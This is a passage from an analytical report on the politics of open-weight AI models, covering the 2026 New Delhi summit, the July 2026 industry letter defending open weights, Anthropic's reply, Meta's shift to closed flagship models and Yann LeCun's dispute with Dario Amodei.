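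Openness still had political support in New Delhi. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, advocated open source in his opening speech. Britain's AI minister had said before the summit that the UK would become "the home of open source AI", a much more supportive position than British officials had taken in 2023.

### OpenUK's complaints

OpenUK was pleased with the attention to open source but thought people were misusing the term. Its main example was Sarvam. The Indian government had put about $24 million into the company and said in 2025 that Sarvam's models would be open source. Sarvam launched two language models at the summit amid announcements about open source, but their licence required the company's written permission for any commercial use.

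OpenUK called this open-washing, which means claiming credit for openness without granting the freedoms that go with it. The charge was fair on the day of the launch, but Sarvam had promised to release the weights the following week, and its release under the Apache 2.0 licence addressed the complaint about commercial use.

The second complaint was about who had power at the summit. India had opened it to the public, and OpenUK counted dozens of events on open source and related subjects. But OpenUK found that fewer people took part in the most important conversations than the hundred or so who had been at Bletchley. Sixteen chief executives of wealthy companies joined a roundtable that included no civil society or open-source organisations. Brock warned that governments would fail to build the open systems they wanted if they did not consult people who knew how to build them.

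Open source had some representation among the executives. According to Digital Watch's summary of the afternoon session, Mensch promoted open models as a common good and a remedy for concentrated markets. But he attended as the head of a company that sells AI and could not represent non-profits or volunteer programmers. Alexandr Wang of Meta, which had argued prominently for openness at Bletchley, talked mainly about helping small businesses through WhatsApp.

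### Misuse on the margins

Some speakers still raised the dangers that had dominated Bletchley. OpenUK quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicting "extremely capable biomodels available open source that could help people create new pathogens". He called for an international AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Brock dismissed him as the biggest naysayer and pointed out that open source could hurt OpenAI's profits. Altman's commercial interest is a reason to check his claim, but it does not make the claim false. OpenAI had also published open-weight models itself six months earlier.

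Mittal, who reviewed ten public discussions at the summit, also found that misuse remained a major concern for many kinds of participant. She added that the spread of AI agents could change the risks. Maintainers of open-source software had a more ordinary problem with people using AI to submit large amounts of poor code, which volunteers then had to check.

Participants also wanted shared open-source tools to test models for bias, security flaws and weaknesses in neglected languages. Some added that publishing the tools would not be enough if companies kept the faults they found secret. The same concern applies to the New Delhi language pledge, since a company could help build an open benchmark without revealing how badly its own model performed.

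Mozilla rejected the criticism that safety had disappeared from the summit. It argued that participants had discussed harms people could already demonstrate, such as bias and threats to online safety, instead of "human annihilation". These harms matter, but the contrast leaves out much of what governments had worried about at Bletchley. Someone could use a model to help make a pathogen or break into a power company and cause a disaster without threatening all of humanity.

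### Why the pledges have no safety thresholds

The openness campaign is a weak explanation for the lack of thresholds in the New Delhi pledges. Meta and Mistral both accepted the idea of thresholds at Seoul, so developers can publish weights and still promise to hold back a dangerous model. Most of the known New Delhi signatories that had also signed at Seoul were better known for closed models, and no account of the announcement mentions them asking for stricter terms.

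The choice of subjects also suggests that openness advocates did not design the pledges. If they had, they probably would not have started with usage data, which closed developers can collect much more easily. They might have asked companies to publish weights, training data or safety tools. And if OpenUK was right that open-source organisations were missing from the important meetings, those organisations had little opportunity to remove anything from the pledges.

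India's own aims fit the pledges much better. On 3 February, more than two weeks before the announcement, a speaker for the Indian hosts said they wanted to "shift the conversation from commitments to outcomes", according to a transcript in the Stimson Center's *Democratizing AI*. Singh and colleagues describe a move from frontier risk towards the spread of AI, its adoption and its effect on development. Usage data would help India follow changes in its job market, and better language tests would help because many Indians do not speak English.

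India also wanted investment. Indian officials reported commitments of more than $250 billion at the summit, which gave the host a reason to avoid demands that foreign companies might refuse. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes Vaishnaw as wanting "collective solutions for mitigating risks", but he did not turn this into a promise that companies had to make.

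India's support for open source is also much older than the summits. According to Mittal, the government has preferred it in purchasing over three decades, mainly because it reduced costs and dependence on foreign suppliers. Mozilla and Mistral gave the policy more publicity, but India did not need them to persuade it.

American policy probably also made thresholds less likely. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, rejected global governance of AI and promoted exports of American technology. The United States and India also agreed to favour regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction. This helps explain why nobody pressed India to revive the Seoul agenda, but there is no evidence that American officials edited the company pledges. American officials only partly shared the openness advocates' aims. Kratsios wanted other countries to achieve sovereignty by buying American AI, while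 Mozilla and Mensch wanted them to depend less on American companies.

Events in November 2026 also suggest that the host's request affects companies' pledges more than openness does. President Emmanuel Macron asked companies to support a Paris Call for AI Safety, and Mistral signed it alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms for their systems, though Mistral cannot shut down copies of its models on other people's computers. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call was too weak. Still, an open-weight developer had again accepted safety language when a government asked for it. However, fears about AI had grown since February, so India might not have obtained the same promise even if it had tried.

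Openness advocates still benefited from India's decision to frame the summit around access and sovereignty. These were their best subjects, and delegations that disagreed about severe risks could agree on them. This made it easier to hold a successful meeting without returning to thresholds, and advocates such as Mozilla defended the result.

### Open models and the Geneva summit

The Swiss hosts of the June 2027 summit in Geneva have two priorities, prosperity and safe use, but these do not show how the hosts will treat open models. OpenUK hopes the Swiss will go further than the New Delhi Declaration. Mittal expects them to discuss whether publicly funded code should be open source by default, because Swiss policy already treats open source as a practical way to gain digital independence.

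She also expects attention to Apertus, the Swiss public model, which would be a good example of a model that several countries could share and adapt without each paying to build its own. But Apertus is not among the most capable models, so it is an easy case for a summit concerned with safe use. The Swiss hosts would face a harder question with a far more capable open model such as Kimi K3.

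## Commercial interests and the changing coalition for open models

Kimi K3 had already caused an argument in Washington. In July 2026, about a week after Moonshot AI announced the model, 25 companies and other organisations published a letter defending open weights while American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla signed, but this time Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia led the campaign, and OpenAI and Google joined within days.

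Most of these companies make money from open models or would lose money if governments restricted those models. That does not make their arguments wrong, and closed developers have a commercial interest in arguing for restrictions. How each party acted when its interests changed is more revealing than the interests themselves.

### Who gains from open models

Meta's interest was the least obvious, because it gave away models that cost a great deal to train. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why in a 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta earns its money from advertising, and he wrote that selling access to models was not its business. Meta needed good AI for its own products, and he did not want to depend on a rival for it, as Meta's phone apps depend on Apple's rules. He also argued that outside developers who adopted Llama would improve the tools around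 it and make it cheaper to run. Meta had already published its server designs, and Zuckerberg said this had saved billions of dollars once suppliers standardised on them.

Mistral started years after OpenAI and had far less money, so free models were a cheap way to find customers. A developer could try one without signing a contract, and the developer's employer might later pay for a stronger closed model or for help running a model on its own computers. Running models in-house appeals to European banks and governments that do not want their data on American servers.

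Mistral also wanted light regulation. In the final talks on the EU's AI Act in late 2023, it opposed binding rules for foundation models, as did France, Germany and Italy. The Act kept such rules but exempted open-source models from some of them. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model, Mistral Large, whose weights it did not publish. Some members of the European Parliament complained because they had heard Mistral described as Europe's open alternative to the American companies.

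Hugging Face earns money from models that other people make. It hosts most of them free and sells storage, computing power and business accounts, so every new open model gives people another reason to use the site. The big cloud companies benefit similarly. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it offered the weights through Hugging Face and services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google can sell access to its closed Gemini models and charge customers to run Meta's open one.

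Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic are among its big customers but are trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips, as Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. If thousands of companies ran open models themselves, Nvidia would have many more customers, few of which could design their own chips.

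The non-profits had no model business to protect. EleutherAI's researchers need weights, and preferably training data, to study how models work. Mozilla wants the public to have some control over a technology that a few companies dominate. Both have taken money from the industry. Google pays Mozilla to be the default search engine in Firefox, and Hugging Face has given money to EleutherAI. But Google's payments don't explain Mozilla's campaign well, because Google's strongest models are closed.

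### The interests of closed developers

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they and their partners can run. A free model of similar quality takes customers from them or forces them to cut prices. In AISI's price comparison, the open model cost a small fraction of what the closed one did. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* noted that both companies were preparing to go public, so they needed to show they could make money.

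Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said more scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, much as LeCun had argued in 2023.

Anthropic has also supported rules that would burden closed developers. It endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Anthropic's support is limited evidence that it is sincere, because a large company can pay for regular testing more easily than a start-up can.

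In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible. But it says that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers from obtaining advanced capabilities.

### Who may call a model open source

The openness advocates were divided over what they were defending. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. In October 2024 it published a definition for AI. To meet it, a developer has to release:

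- the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the model;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The legal terms also have to let anyone use, study, change and share the system for any purpose.

The OSI's definition does not require developers to publish the training data itself. Some free-software campaigners thought this made the definition too weak, because outsiders cannot fully reproduce a model without its data. The OSI chose this rule because some useful data, such as medical records, cannot legally be republished, and a stricter rule would have excluded every model trained on it.

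When the OSI tested its definition of open-source AI on existing models, EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Staff from all three organisations had signed Mozilla's statement a year earlier. Mozilla backed the new definition, but Meta rejected it, arguing that there was no single definition and that older ideas of open source did not fit such complex models.

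Two parts of the Llama licence are clearly incompatible with the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open source. The licence requires a company to get Meta's permission to use the model if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, a rule that affects only a few of Meta's largest rivals. It also forbids certain uses, including weapons development. In the OSI's view, a licence that forbids even one use leaves the developer with power over the user.

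The ban on weapons development is also a safety measure. It is weak, but it is one of the few that a developer still has after release, and a developer that follows the OSI's definition has to give it up. The strictest campaigners for open source therefore want developers to keep less control over misuse than Meta does.

OpenUK's accusation of open-washing against Sarvam in New Delhi is part of the same dispute. The dispute matters most to people who want to examine a model, because they need to know about its training data. A business that only wants a cheap model it can run itself may be satisfied with the weights. The two groups could still work together at the summits, because government restrictions on releasing weights would hurt both.

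### The letter of July 2026

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July in his first post on X. The letter's 25 signatories asked American policymakers to:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and tests;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- treat distillation as a legitimate technique and deal with unlawful copying through targeted measures.

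American officials had accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot, although Kimi K3 was the reason officials were discussing restrictions.

The signatories conceded more than Mozilla's 2023 statement had. They wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or be misused. The break-in at Hugging Face that month was a good example of both.

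The new letter did not explain what a developer should do with a model that is too dangerous to publish. It asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but if nobody can recall a published model, the harms may be demonstrated too late. It also dropped the call in Mozilla's 2023 statement for regulators with the means to monitor large AI systems.

The letter refers to open weights rather than open-source models, so Mozilla could sign beside Meta without accepting that Llama is open source. Mistral's signature was more surprising. In New Delhi, Mensch had urged governments to use local and regional suppliers, and five months later his company signed an appeal for American leadership. Mistral may have worried that American restrictions on foreign open models would affect its own, but this is a guess.

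Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the same letter with a longer list of signatories, had more than 270 by 3 August, including Amazon, Cohere and EleutherAI. The OSI is not on the list, and it is unclear whether anyone asked it to sign.

OpenAI's signature is less surprising given that the company had its own open-weight models and the letter did not require anyone to publish more. A spokesperson had told Axios that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness". Forlini suspected that OpenAI also signed because it did not want the government deciding which models companies could offer. After the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

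Google's DeepMind unit had also proposed a way to test models before release. On 14 July its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, according to Axios. A company could support both this plan and the letter, because the signatories opposed premature restrictions without saying which restrictions would be premature.

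Other signatories were more open about money. Replit sells programming tools that run on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome.

The letter is therefore good evidence that many American technology companies opposed a ban on open models. It is much weaker evidence of how many would accept limits on a particular dangerous model or publish their own best work.

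### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on its website late on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

Amodei was most worried that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He thought it didn't matter to that danger whether a model's weights were public, since the most dangerous model might be one that an army kept secret. His second worry was that models might be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or might not behave as their developers intend. He accepted the familiar argument that open weights can make these risks greater. But a ban on American businesses using open-weight models would not help, because attackers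 are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and increase competition. He rejected the assumption that wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a very capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when things go well. The signatories had argued mainly from cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours. Both sides could be right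 about their own example, which is a good reason to test for each danger separately.

The testing rule would treat open and closed models alike, but open-weight developers would find it harder to meet because their safeguards would have to survive retraining. It could therefore prevent some of the most capable open releases, which is part of what openness advocates fear. It would still be much narrower than a ban, because developers could release a model that passed. Amodei did not specify what should happen to a model that failed.

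Dario Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation would also help Anthropic commercially. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models and undercut American prices, and both measures would slow them down. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition but wrote that this had never been his goal. Chip controls could provide some of the same protection, although he had supported them for years and they would hardly affect open models from Meta or Mistral.

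Sacks later dismissed Amodei's testing plan as a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

### Meta keeps its best models closed

Meta signed the letter three and a half months after releasing a closed flagship model. Zuckerberg had prepared for the closed release in July 2025, writing in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. By then Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Meta was rebuilding its AI teams. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer.

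Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveiled its first public model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta did not release the weights and offered outside access only to selected partners, so Fortune (2026) called the model "even more proprietary" than its rivals' paid ones. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

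In August, Meta published the small Muse Glimmer model along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that Washington should help American open models compete instead of restricting foreign ones. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and wanted an argument that would win over users and the government.

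Meta kept the promise, but by then version 1.2 was no longer its best model:

| Date in 2026 | Meta's release | Weights at release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Open |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | Open |

*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some distance, though behind the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Lambert was less impressed by its licence, which he says requires products that use the model to display "Built with Muse" and companies with revenue above $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta. He says the licence also forbids some uses and that its terms extend to the model's outputs. He called the model "extremely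 not open-source" by the standards of traditional software. Meta's announcement accurately called it "open-weight", although Zuckerberg's August essay had still used "open source".

Meta keeps the weights of Muse Wonder, its most powerful model, secret. Wang has said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) contrasts this with Zuckerberg's earlier suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

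The security reason has some substance, since Meta's own safety report rated the first Muse Spark as high risk before safeguards. But Meta's business had changed too. In 2024 Zuckerberg defended open release partly by saying that Meta did not sell access to models, whereas Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the new model is available to developers through the company's own service. The danger and the commercial interest grew at about the same time, so an outsider cannot tell which mattered more.

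Meta's commitment to openness was conditional. It told the British government in 2023 that some models would not be suitable for open release, so keeping Muse Spark closed did not break a promise. But Meta had let people think of it as the leading defender of open models, and it now does roughly what OpenAI does, selling access to its best model and giving away a weaker one.

Mistral planned a more open release for its latest model, Mistral Large 4. The company announced the model in October as a challenger to the leading Chinese open-weight models, but Lambert noted on 17 October that it had not yet published the weights.

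### LeCun after Meta

Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started AMI Labs. The company works on "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end.

LeCun kept campaigning for openness. In June 2026 he gave a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week (Vaughan-Nichols, *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, 2026). The same month, at a Paris trade fair, he condemned the American government for blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. He compared this to banning the printing press (Kitson, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). These were a competitor's closed models, so he was defending access to AI in general, not only to open models.

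LeCun defended open models while Meta was publishing Llama and continued to do so after Meta had closed its best ones, which is good evidence that he had not been speaking only for his employer. However, he has an interest of his own. He believes language models are a dead end, and if he is right, fears about them are probably exaggerated and investors should fund approaches like his.

LeCun's attacks on Amodei became more personal. In an October interview, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). On 22 November he accused Amodei of having hyped the dangers for years "so that open models would be made illegal, and he would stay in control". Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that he used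 them as a tactic.

*Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) explains that LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress. Amodei had warned that a company loses control of a model once it releases the weights. Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla had conceded much the same in their letter four months before LeCun's post.
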